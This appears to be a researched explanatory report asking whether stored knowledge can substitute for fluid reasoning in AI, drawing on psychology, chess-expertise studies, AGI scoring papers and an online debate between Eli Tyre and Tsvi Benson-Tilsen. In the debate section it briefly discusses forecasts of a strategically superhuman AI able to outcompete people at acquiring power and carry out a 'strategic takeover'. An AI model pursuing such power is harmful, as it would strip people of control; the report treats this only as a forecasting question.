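# Can stored knowledge replace fluid reasoning in AI, and what would that mean for automating research and engineering?

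## What do "crystallised" and "fluid" intelligence mean for people and for machines?

Crystallised intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills already learned. Fluid intelligence, also called fluid reasoning, is the ability to solve problems for which one has little relevant prior learning. A doctor relies mostly on crystallised intelligence to recognise a common rash, but needs more fluid intelligence when the symptoms match nothing in the textbooks. Psychologists introduced the two terms in the 1940s to describe differences between people, and AI researchers have since applied them to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

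Researchers apply these terms to AI to help predict what it could automate. LLMs hold far more learned knowledge than any person, yet many researchers think these models reason less well than people about unfamiliar problems. If knowledge can make up for weak reasoning, LLMs might automate most research and engineering without ever matching people at fluid reasoning. If it cannot, their progress could stall on problems outside their training. Both claims require definitions of "fluid" and "crystallised" that fit machines, and the definitions from psychology do not fully apply.

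### The distinction in psychology

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Charles Spearman explained this with a single general factor, while Raymond Cattell argued for two. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* recounts that Cattell presented the idea at a 1941 conference of the American Psychological Association. He developed it in papers published in 1943 and 1963. His doctoral student John Horn added more broad abilities. Psychologists later merged their scheme with John Carroll's work, and the resulting Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory underlies many modern IQ tests.

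Fluid and crystallised ability are measured with different kinds of test. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard measure of fluid ability, the test-taker sees a grid of abstract shapes with one piece missing and has to work out the rule that determines the missing piece. In a letter-sets test, the test-taker looks for the group of letters that breaks the rule followed by the others. In tests of crystallised ability, the test-taker gives the meanings of words or names pictured objects. *Relationship of prefrontal brain lateralization to optimal cognitive function differs with age* used tests of these kinds and added measures of speed and working memory to the fluid score. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* also counts numeracy, knowledge of history and specialised skill in a particular field as crystallised ability, so the term covers a programmer's practised routines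 as well as facts.

The two abilities also age differently. In Kevin McGrew's restatement of the Horn–Cattell model, which appears in *Crystallized and fluid intelligence of university students with intellectual disability*, fluid intelligence is "vulnerable" and peaks in the early twenties, while crystallised intelligence is "maintained" and grows into the sixties. Norms for the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, broadly fit this. According to *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, verbal comprehension peaks at ages 45–54 and stays fairly level until 70–74, while processing speed declines steadily from the youngest adults onwards. Such norms compare different people at one time, so differences between generations can distort them, although the verbal peak falls at the same age with or without an adjustment for education. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing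 Speed* cites evidence that different fluid abilities peak and decline at quite different ages. It also raises the possibility that older people use accumulated knowledge to compensate for fluid losses, which is the human version of this report's question about machines.

Cattell's explanation for why the two abilities correlate is now called investment theory. A baby starts with fluid ability and uses it to learn, and what the child learns becomes crystallised intelligence. If two pupils hear the same lesson, the one who reasons better learns more from it. Until adolescence, crystallised intelligence consists largely of the school curriculum, as *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* explains, and afterwards it diverges with people's studies, jobs and hobbies. Opportunity also matters, because a quick child in a poor school is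 offered less to learn.

The evidence for this account is mixed. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. Their initial fluid intelligence did not significantly predict how much their crystallised intelligence changed, though an effect could have been too slow or small to detect in one year. Earlier studies conflict too. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reviews some that fit investment theory and others that found no effect or the reverse pattern. It also describes a rival "mutualism" model, in which abilities help one another to grow.

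Whichever side of this dispute is right, wide knowledge in a person is decent evidence of quick learning, because people have to learn everything they know within one lifetime and with a human memory. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, attributes the strong correlation in people to these limits on time and capacity. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes a similar point about chess. People aren't born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used general ability to learn it and could probably have learned much else. A chess program may have reached the same strength by a method that works only for chess.

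The same problem affects any test designed for people. A matrices puzzle measures fluid reasoning in someone who has seen few such puzzles, but it measures mostly practice in a system that has trained on a million of them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* therefore warns against inferring broad capacities from an AI system's excellent performance on an IQ test. It also warns against inferring a lack of general intelligence from failure on some seemingly obvious task.

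### How a language model gets its abilities

An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network is given passages from a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "The best pet is a", after which both "dog" and "cat" are plausible. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in these predictions, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Facts, grammar, programming languages and common patterns of argument all help with prediction, so the network learns a great deal of each.

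Many current models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers give the model problems whose answers a verifier can check automatically, for example by comparing a final number with the known answer or running a suite of tests on code. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. RLVR therefore works most directly on tasks with a reliable verifier. Researchers disagree about whether it creates new ability or mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

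Developers normally freeze a model's weights before they release it. After that, the model learns only through in-context learning, which means adapting to information in the prompt or working session without changing the weights. If a user types in the rules of a newly invented card game, the model may play it passably for the rest of the session. It won't know the rules in the next session unless the user or some outside memory supplies them again.

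Chain of thought is the intermediate working that a model writes before its answer. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so a model that writes ten thousand tokens of working uses far more computation than one that answers at once. It can also draw on its earlier steps. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) say in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that such models can also search for promising answers while they work, at a higher running cost.

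One of the definitions now in use among AI researchers comes close to matching pretraining with crystallised intelligence and chain of thought with fluid intelligence.

### Three definitions for machines

Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (2025), in the newsletter *Strange Cities*, defines both terms by how much a system computes when answering a problem. Crystallised intelligence is the performance the system reaches with only a little computation, such as a single pass through the network. Fluid intelligence is the further improvement it gains by using as much computation as it can. Chess at a few seconds a move depends mainly on crystallised intelligence, while slow chess draws more on fluid intelligence.

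Anyone with access to a model can apply this definition by running the model with little or no chain of thought, running it again with a long one, and comparing the scores. The definition also connects crystallised intelligence with what computer scientists call amortised computation, which is work done once during training so that later answers need little further computation. It doesn't take into account how the system came to think well, so a model that improves with time because it has drilled the relevant methods is treated the same as one that devises them on the spot.

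Chollet, then a researcher at Google, separates skill from the efficiency of acquiring it. If two systems start with the same priors, meaning the knowledge they have before any learning, and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, he considers the one that ends up more skilled to be more intelligent. Priors and practice must be equal because, he observes, a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Drawing on Cattell's theory, he links skill to crystallised intelligence and the ability to acquire it to fluid intelligence. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to test fluid intelligence in machines.

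In his formal version, Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it generates. In a training phase, the system is given a series of situations from a task, receives scores and other feedback, and keeps revising the program. In an evaluation phase, the finished program handles new situations on its own, and its skill is its average total score over all possible evaluations. The program can have a working memory and handle some novelty within the task, but the intelligence belongs to the process that generated it. In Chollet's example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is the intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program.

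An LLM fits this scheme in two ways, which can lead to different conclusions. If the intelligent system is the whole training process and the frozen model is its product, the system looks inefficient, because it consumes far more text than a person could read. If the intelligent system is the released model, it acquires skill through in-context learning, and its experience is the contents of the prompt. A model that learns the invented card game from one page of rules then does rather well, though everything it learned in pretraining counts among its priors.

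Greenblatt divides fluid intelligence in much the same way. He distinguishes short-run fluid intelligence, or adaptation within a task, from a longer-run kind that he suggests may amount to sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves with each example or trial. He judges that current LLMs have high crystallised intelligence and lower fluid intelligence, and that they are relatively better at short-run adaptation than at the longer-run kind. A single score for "fluid intelligence" would hide that difference, which matters for work such as research, where someone may spend months learning from one project.

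### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose developers train a model on thousands of problems from mathematics competitions, with many attempts at each, then give it a new one. It fails when it has to answer at once, but when it can write twenty thousand tokens of working, it tries two approaches, abandons both and solves the problem with a third. By Cotton-Barratt's definition, this success shows fluid intelligence, because the model had no answer until it thought about the problem.

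By Chollet's definition, the same success is largely crystallised intelligence. Competition problems draw on a limited stock of techniques, and the model has practised them more than any student could. Even its readiness to drop a failing approach may be a habit learned in training. A student who reached the same score after fifty practice problems would show much more intelligence in Chollet's sense. Under Greenblatt's division, the evidence is mixed. The model's use of its two failures is some evidence of short-run adaptation, but its training on thousands of problems suggests low sample efficiency.

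The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Someone who learns a new game in three rounds and then plays it by reflex would score high on fluid intelligence at that game by Chollet's measure but low by Cotton-Barratt's, because they gain little from extra thinking time.

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, comes close to the competition example. It reportedly scored 99.5% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, slightly above OpenAI's o3. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested both, with 22 other models, on proofs in a bare logical notation where remembered mathematics is of little use and a program checks the result. There o4-mini consistently placed in the bottom half, and on one proof-writing task it scored 6% against 22% for o3. Both models can reason at length, so that ability alone does not explain why their order changed.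 One possible explanation is that o4-mini relies more heavily on practised material. But the proofs also demand exact execution in an unfamiliar notation, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often have a good strategy for a proof and then make mistakes in the formal steps. They also report rapid progress in later models, which score well on several of the basic tasks, though the hardest tasks are still far from solved.

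From here on, this report uses "fluid" in Chollet's sense unless otherwise noted. It refers to success that relevant prior learning does little to explain, so a long chain of thought counts as fluid reasoning only to the extent that practice on similar problems doesn't account for it. Fluid intelligence is easier to measure under Cotton-Barratt's definition, but that definition would make the report's main question hard to state. A model whose long reasoning consisted entirely of drilled routines would already have high fluid intelligence on his terms, so we couldn't ask whether drilled routines can replace fluid reasoning.

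"Little relevant prior learning" is a matter of degree, however, because even reading a problem draws on prior learning. The mechanisms inside LLMs illustrate this. Beckmann and Queloz describe a range that runs from memorised fragments of text and statistics about which words follow which, through rough heuristics that exploit shallow correlations, to compact "circuits" that connect many facts through a principle. One model can use several of these on the same task. Training can also move a skill from the bottom of the range towards the top. In what researchers call grokking, a model appears for a long time only to memorise its examples, then abruptly begins to handle unseen ones well, typically while becoming simpler inside.

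Ways of learning can crystallise too. Cattell's crystallised intelligence included the ability to gain further knowledge through familiar learning strategies, according to *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*. The online essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* treats crystallised and fluid intelligence as continuous. One reader suggests in reply that varied training may leave a model with crystallised heuristics for exploring a problem and updating on what it finds. If so, a model could handle a fairly new situation by applying well-practised methods for handling new situations. Only tests at increasing distances from the training data can settle how far such methods reach.

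Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a critic of confident forecasts that human-level AI is near, doubts that the distinction is especially important, clear or useful, and uses it largely because other people do. He prefers to speak of general intelligence, by which he means something like the ability to achieve goals across many domains, divided by the inputs used. He also suspects that forecasters misjudge which abilities produce a given performance. An LLM may do well on a task because its training text already contained the products of human thought, in which case its success would be weak evidence that it could have originated them.

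This objection applies to sorting individual answers into two categories. It applies less to a distinction of degree, and Benson-Tilsen's own ratio of achievement to inputs is similar to Chollet's efficiency. Applying either measure to a model requires knowing what it trained on, which the leading developers seldom disclose in detail.

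## What is the argument that knowledge can stand in for reasoning?

Greenblatt argued in a short 2026 comment that LLMs have high crystallised but lower fluid intelligence. The replies grew into a long exchange between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Eli Tyre, who briefs policymakers about AI. Tyre made an unusually thorough case for substitution, which means reaching the same performance with more stored knowledge and less fluid reasoning. Benson-Tilsen disputed most of it.

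### Tyre's argument

Tyre considered the AI models of early 2026 better than himself at almost all technical thinking, citing their gold-medal results in mathematics olympiads and their high rankings in competitive programming. Yet he thought that Claude 4.6, then a leading model from Anthropic, had quite weak fluid intelligence. His explanation was that "you can make up for moderately weak intelligence with a lot of knowledge".

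Tyre then argues that most people, most of the time, carry out what he calls routine cognitive operations, and that almost nothing they do requires fluid intelligence. Even those who do reason afresh on the job could often do as well or better with a huge memory of past cases. For example, one engineer might work out from the physics why a pump is vibrating, while another who has seen ten thousand broken pumps recognises the fault. Tyre thinks even geniuses spend most of their time on work that can be done from experience, such as setting up experiments and solving ordinary engineering problems.

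No human engineer has seen ten thousand broken pumps in every industry. AI systems can train for much longer than a person and seem able to memorise far more, though Greenblatt finds it unclear why. Tyre therefore expects knowledge to stand in for reasoning much more in AI than it does in people.

Tyre concludes that developers might build a strategically superhuman AI from "a lattice of more-or-less specialized superhuman skills", such as engineering, persuasion and corporate strategy. By this he means an AI that can outcompete people at acquiring and using power. The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* defines strategically superhuman agents as better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. It treats this ability as a broad space of skills tied to particular situations, which is roughly what Tyre's lattice would provide. Tyre expects most of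 these skills to come from reinforcement learning and their breadth to come from pretraining, so "knowledge" in his argument includes practised skill.

Tyre also describes a less extreme outcome, in which AI systems do almost all human labour but a few geniuses still supply the critical insights in science. Substituting knowledge for reasoning would then be enough to automate most work, but not all of science.

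### Three routes and their probabilities

Substitution is one of three routes that Tyre sees to extremely powerful AI. When Benson-Tilsen asked how likely each was, he gave these figures and made clear that they were crude guesses:

- Strategically superhuman AI turns out not to need strong fluid intelligence: 80%.
- LLM-based agents gain fluid intelligence on the present course, through ideas that aren't very clever: 40%.
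- One or two breakthroughs are missing, and researchers helped by armies of AI agents find them soon: 30%.

The three probabilities aren't meant to sum to 100%, because the claim that strategic power doesn't need fluid intelligence could be true alongside either of the other two. Those two exclude each other, since present methods can't both lead to fluid intelligence and still need a breakthrough to reach it. Their combined probability is 70%. The chance that at least one of the three claims holds is therefore between 80% and 100%, depending on how much they overlap. It would be 94% if the 80% claim about strategic power were independent of the other two, but Tyre didn't say it was.

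Benson-Tilsen had said that roughly equal probabilities would look strange unless some shared belief explained them, such as that current systems are already close to general intelligence. Tyre partly accepted this, and said he can't easily tell a world that lacks one key idea from a world that lacks only engineering, so he gives them similar weight.

Only the 80% figure is about substituting knowledge for reasoning. Tyre gave it in response to Benson-Tilsen's wording that one can get an AI capable of strategic takeover without artificial general intelligence (AGI). That wording is about what is possible and gives no date. Tyre also objected mildly to calling strong fluid intelligence "AGI", since the dispute is partly about how much a system could do without it. The 30% route instead concerns whether systems with weak fluid reasoning could help invent something stronger.

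### Objections to the premises

Current models may be better at fluid reasoning than Tyre supposes, and if so, knowledge explains less of their success. Chollet wrote in January 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that a system that passes the first version of ARC shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", but that a pass reveals little about how close the system is to human intelligence. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* mentions that LLMs also do well at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, without specialised reinforcement learning.

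Some test scores support this objection. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored two OpenAI models out of ten on each of ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. One is "on-the-spot reasoning", which means solving new problems without relying exclusively on learned habits. Between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7, mathematics from 4 to 10, and general knowledge from 8 to 9. The large gain in mathematics therefore came with a large gain in reasoning and almost none in measured knowledge.

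However, the knowledge test covers only what most well-educated adults know, so it barely measures the specialist knowledge Tyre has in mind. GPT-5 may also have been trained on problems like those in the reasoning test, in which case part of its score of 7 reflects crystallised rather than fluid intelligence. The scores cast doubt on the claim that models have weak fluid intelligence but don't refute it.

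Some failures that look like weak reasoning may come from a lack of context or memory instead. One commenter who works with Claude finds that it mostly fails when it lacks context and improves as he tells it more about the problem and the dead ends he has already tried. Another compares a released model to a brilliant person with amnesia, who would also struggle to develop new concepts. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which fits that comparison. On this view, better memory might fix much of what Tyre attributes to weak fluid intelligence.

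Tyre bases the claim that most human work is routine on how much time people spend on each kind of mental work, but time can be a poor guide to importance. A biologist might spend two hours choosing a question and six months running the experiments, yet a bad choice would waste the six months. Benson-Tilsen expects the most important steps to remain bottlenecks that only people can handle. He also thinks that people use more general intelligence at work than Tyre allows. His example is a shop's floor manager, who relies mainly on practised skill but still applies some general intelligence. Tyre accepts that some steps will still need people, since his nearly automated world needs geniuses. He and Benson-Tilsen disagree about how common those steps are and how much they hold up everything else.

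Few people dispute that AI can store more knowledge than a person, but that knowledge helps only if the AI can use it. Tyre concedes that LLMs finish training with a massive library of concepts that they can't use as deftly as a human can. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that general-purpose training data could run out between 2026 and 2032. Developers would then have to collect or generate specialised data, and abilities would grow mainly in the fields they chose. Tyre replies that models now improve through RLVR on generated problems, which need a verifier but no new human text.

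Someone or something also has to combine the skills in the lattice. Suppose a manufacturer's main supplier goes bankrupt in the same week that a regulator bans a material the manufacturer uses. An AI with superhuman skills in contract law and materials engineering might still not notice that a redesign would solve both problems. Developers can train the AI to combine skills if such combinations recur, but if each one is new, the AI has to rely on its general reasoning, which Tyre assumes is weak. Another reply to Greenblatt's post identified this ability to combine narrow skills as one of the main uncertainties.

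### What does a solved task show?

Benson-Tilsen's most important objection is to how Tyre extrapolates from tasks that AI has already mastered. When LLMs became good at writing software, Tyre concluded that software needs less general intelligence than he had thought, and that tasks in general probably do too. Benson-Tilsen accepts the first conclusion, but argues that if a system without much general intelligence can do a task, then the task doesn't need it, and the system's success is weak evidence about tasks that do need it.

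The tasks a machine has already mastered may not be representative of the rest, because a machine first masters the tasks that suit it. A machine with little fluid reasoning might have mastered sixty out of a hundred kinds of task. If those sixty were a random sample, we could expect it to master many of the other forty. But its record so far would look the same if the sixty all needed little fluid reasoning and the other forty needed a great deal.

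Tyre replies that software engineering and inventing new algorithms seem to share many mental operations, so he would be surprised if the abilities behind them were almost completely separate. Benson-Tilsen answers that "coding" is too broad a category to support this inference. Building a standard website and devising a new algorithm are both coding, but the website resembles thousands of earlier ones. He thinks that skill at building such websites is much weaker evidence of an ability to devise new algorithms in an LLM than in a person.

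Benson-Tilsen's objection could become circular if people applied it only after the fact. Whenever AI mastered a task, a sceptic could say the task had never needed general intelligence, and no result would count against the objection. Benson-Tilsen avoids this by naming some tests in advance, including whether AI systems produce new concepts that people go on to use in science or industry, and whether they learn from very few examples. In an earlier discussion, he wrote that he would be very surprised to see a system soon match modern models on language tasks after training on a thousandth as much human data.

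In that discussion he also expected AI, broadly defined, to eliminate some millions of jobs within ten years, so his objection is compatible with a great deal of automation. He objects to the inference that because AI has mastered these tasks, it will master the rest by the same means. Tyre could still be right about automation if most of the economy consists of tasks that need little fluid reasoning, but he would have to show that by looking at the tasks AI has not yet mastered.

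### Making "substitute" exact

Tyre's claim is that crystallised intelligence can replace fluid intelligence "to a large extent". This leaves open how much extra knowledge it takes to make up for a given shortage of reasoning, and whether there comes a point where no amount is enough. Economists ask the same questions about machines and workers, and they often use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function to answer them:

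Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)F^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is performance on a task, K is stored knowledge and practised skill, and F is fluid reasoning. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much K counts relative to F. The exponent r, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), is a more intuitive measure of the same thing, and higher values mean easier replacement.

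Neither Tyre nor Benson-Tilsen used this function. The numbers here are only an illustration, since nobody has a unit for measuring K or F. Suppose a is 0.5, an AI system has K = 100 and F = 10, and a human expert has K = 30 and F = 30. The expert's performance is 30 for any value of r, because the two inputs are equal, but the AI's performance depends heavily on r.

At r = 1 the function is an ordinary average, so the AI scores (100 + 10)/2 = 55. One unit of knowledge always replaces one unit of reasoning, which is full substitution.

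As r approaches 0, the function becomes a geometric mean, and the AI scores the square root of 100 × 10, or about 32. Doubling K now makes up for halving F. This is partial substitution, in which knowledge can still compensate for any shortage of reasoning as long as some remains, but each further unit of reasoning lost takes more knowledge to replace than the last.

At r = −1 the function is a harmonic mean, and the AI scores 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/10), or about 18. More knowledge shrinks the first fraction but leaves the second at 0.05, so no amount of knowledge can raise the score above 1/0.05 = 20.

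| | r = 1 | r close to 0 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | infinite | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI performance with K = 100, F = 10 | 55 | 32 | 18 |
| After a tenfold increase in K | 505 | 100 | 19.8 |
| After a doubling of F instead | 60 | 45 | 33 |
| K that the AI needs to match the expert's 30, with F = 10 | 50 | 90 | no amount is enough |

The same AI is well ahead of the expert in the first column, slightly ahead in the second and far behind in the third. A developer's best strategy also depends on r. Increasing knowledge tenfold helps much more than doubling reasoning when r is 1, but it barely helps when r is −1.

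Every negative value of r produces a cap, though the cap can be too high to matter. With the same a and F, the cap is 20 at r = −1 but about 10,000 at r = −0.1. So even if we proved that a task always requires some fluid reasoning, that wouldn't show that AI needs as much of it as people have.

In these terms, Tyre believes r is fairly high for most valuable tasks. Benson-Tilsen's selection argument implies that r varies between tasks and that AI will master those with a high r first. If so, an estimate of r based on the tasks AI already does well would be too high for the rest.

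The function treats K and F as separate inputs, but *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* points out that knowledge has to come from somewhere, and that LLMs can draw on data that people produced. Much of an LLM's K is therefore the product of people's fluid reasoning. The less people have thought about a problem, the less of this knowledge there is to draw on. The function also has no term for computation. Benson-Tilsen accepts that brute computation can make up for weak intelligence in board games and in some tasks with automatic checking, so a system with low F and little knowledge could still succeed by trying many possibilities.

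### Two published scores that make different choices

Anyone who combines several abilities into one measure of AI has to decide how far strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. Two papers from 2025 apply opposite rules to the same test results.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They add up the points for their ten abilities, which gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. They test each ability separately because a system might pass a broader task through what they call compensatory strategies. But adding the scores still lets knowledge compensate for weak reasoning, because a point for either counts the same. This corresponds to r = 1 in the function above. A system that scored nothing on on-the-spot reasoning and full marks on everything else would still reach 90%.

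Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that such a total can hide a complete failure in an essential ability. He uses the same family of averages as the elasticity function above, extended to ten equally weighted inputs, with p in place of r. He then averages the score over values of p from 1 down to −1. His version of the GPT-5 results starts from a total of 58.

| | Ordinary average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Fourati's final score |
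|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's score thus falls from 58% to 24%, though its abilities are unchanged. The harmonic mean is so low because the model scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. That ability is closer to the longer-run learning that Greenblatt distinguishes from adaptation within a single task. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, one of its better results, so the fall isn't evidence that knowledge can't make up for weak reasoning.

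The stricter figures also depend on what Fourati substitutes for zero scores. He uses a tiny positive number because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. A number a thousand times larger would still be tiny, but it would double GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to about 32, because the tenth root of 1,000 is roughly 2. He also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory-storage score of 30%, and finds a large improvement, although the ordinary average would rise by only 3 points.

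Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than the ordinary average of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles, where two configurations of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because percentages from different tests don't share a scale, and an easier test would have matched the ordinary average better. He also argues from psychology that people's mental abilities depend on one another. For instance, limits on working memory restrict reasoning. That is a reason to expect a low r in people, but an AI system may reach the same result in another way.

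Both papers choose the degree of compensation in advance instead of estimating it from performance on real work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. To estimate r, researchers would need to hold a system's fluid reasoning roughly constant, add relevant knowledge, and see whether its performance on a task keeps rising or levels off.

### Can knowledge cover every case?

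The simplest way to replace reasoning with knowledge would be a lookup table that lists every possible question with its answer. A system with such a table would never have to reason. For most interesting tasks, though, the table would be impossibly large. Chess has roughly 10^43 possible positions, and a computer that had recorded a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 20 quadrillion. Language has far more possibilities, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. Most of these are nonsense, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to list.

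LLMs answer questions that appear nowhere in their training text, so they must store something more general than a list of answers. For example, a table of the products of every pair of ten-digit numbers would need roughly 10^20 entries, but a child who knows the 100 products of single digits and a procedure for carrying and adding can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The procedure is crystallised knowledge, yet it works on any new multiplication problem, though not on other kinds of problem.

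This makes the substitution argument more plausible than the lookup table makes it seem. Knowledge doesn't have to include every case if it includes procedures that cover every case of a given kind. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests judging a learned pattern's generality by how many tasks it is relevant to, and describes more fluid systems as fitting a lot of useful behaviour into little space. On that account, a system that acquired enough general procedures would gradually become hard to tell apart from one with fluid intelligence.

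Chollet doubts that a stock of procedures can ever be enough. He thinks developers of current AI try to prepare their systems for every situation so that the systems never need intelligence, and that this must fail, mainly because the world keeps changing. If the range of situations were fixed, developers could keep reducing the gaps by adding training data. But new technologies, laws and rivals create situations that no earlier data could have contained.

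Automation doesn't require a system to be ready for everything, however. If an AI handles 98% of insurance claims and passes the rest to a person, the insurer has automated most of the work, even though the AI fails on every unusual claim. Gaps matter more in strategic conflict, because an opponent can look for them and exploit them. A chess player who relies on memorised openings has this problem whenever an opponent makes an early move that the player hasn't memorised a reply to. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger against Tyre's claim about strategic power than against his claim about automation.

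Tyre answers that a system could prepare for new situations when they arise. It would design a training environment for the unfamiliar problem, practise there, and add the new skill to its lattice, while its fluid intelligence stayed weak. He considers it an open question how far a system could get with specialised knowledge and the ability to train more of it. Such a system would need to recognise that its existing skills don't fit, then build a practice task that resembles the real one and has a reliable way to score attempts. Another participant in the discussion thought such training might be efficient enough if AI could formulate the tasks automatically, but judged that AI could not do this in 2026.

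Practice also takes time, and a system that learns little from each attempt needs many attempts. An insurer can wait a week for its AI to train before accepting a new kind of claim, but a pilot may have only a few minutes to respond when instruments fail in a combination nobody has seen before.

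## How far has knowledge replaced reasoning in human experts and earlier AI programs?

Researchers were testing versions of Tyre's argument long before language models existed. Psychologists compared experts with beginners to see whether experts reason better or mostly know more. In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software that could do only simple logic. More recently, developers of game-playing programs have switched off a program's ability to look ahead and measured how well it plays using only its trained knowledge. In all three cases, knowledge replaced a great deal of reasoning, but extra reasoning usually still helped.

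### Chess masters

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found few differences between how chess masters and weaker players think. Masters considered about as many moves and looked about as far ahead. But they mostly considered good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. Masters could also rebuild a position from memory almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

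In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested this memory in a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a published game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The positions came from about the 21st move, when 24 to 26 pieces were still in play. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

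A generally better memory would have helped the master on the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as one item. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but five chunks of four or five pieces each cover most of a board. When a player paused for two seconds or more while rebuilding a position, Chase and Simon treated the pause as a boundary between chunks. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the work with other players and found this boundary robust, although its masters used much larger chunks.

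In a follow-up with nine new positions, the master recognised four of the games within a second. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the other five, so he wasn't simply remembering whole games. His knowledge consisted of parts, or chunks, that recur in many games, so it worked on positions he had never seen. Psychologists usually estimate that a master stores about 50,000 chunks.

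Three players is a small sample, and later experiments corrected one detail by showing that stronger players also remember random positions slightly better. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. An extra 400 points on the Elo rating scale, a gap at which the higher-rated player should score about 91%, went with about five more pieces recalled from real positions but only one more from random ones. Gobet and Simon argue that even this small advantage comes from knowledge, because familiar chunks sometimes appear on a random board by chance. Their computer simulation also recalled random positions better after it had learned more chunks from real games.

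These experiments measured memory, but a player who remembers a position well still has to choose a move. Chase and Simon think the same chunks also bring good moves to mind, which would explain de Groot's findings. Masters then check those moves by looking ahead. Their knowledge makes each minute of reasoning more productive, but they still need to reason.

Fluid ability may also help people acquire the chunks. Gobet and Simon reported in 1996 that chess skill had shown no correlation with general mental ability. Twenty years later Alexander Burgoyne, David Hambrick and colleagues pooled a larger set of studies and found a correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning of about 0.24 overall, about 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults. The correlation may be lower among adults because reasoning matters most while a player is still learning. It may also be lower because many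 of the adults were strong players, and a correlation shrinks when a study leaves out most of the people who never became good.

### Does knowledge cancel out differences in ability?

Hambrick has spent much of his career measuring people's working memory, the capacity to hold and process information over a few seconds, and testing whether it matters less to those who know a subject well. Working memory is closely related to fluid reasoning, but not the same.

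In 2002 Hambrick and Randall Engle tested 181 adults who varied widely in age, working memory and knowledge of baseball. They listened to invented radio commentaries on baseball games and then answered questions about them. Knowing baseball helped a great deal. People with better working memory also remembered more, and this advantage was as large among baseball experts as among novices. Knowledge didn't narrow the gap between younger and older listeners either.

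Elizabeth Meinz and Hambrick found the same pattern in 2010 among 57 pianists sight-reading unfamiliar music. How much the pianists had practised explained about 45% of the differences in their performance. Working memory explained a further 7%, and it helped the most practised pianists as much as the others.

Such results suggest that practice doesn't make working memory irrelevant, but they don't show that knowledge can't compensate for ability, although they are often cited as evidence of that. A pianist with a poor working memory can still catch up by practising more. If practice and working memory are roughly unrelated, the figures imply that about 0.4 standard deviations of extra practice make up for one standard deviation less working memory. In the elasticity model, two factors whose benefits simply add together are full substitutes. If reasoning capped performance, working memory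 should matter more among the pianists who had practised most, because they would be the ones held back by it.

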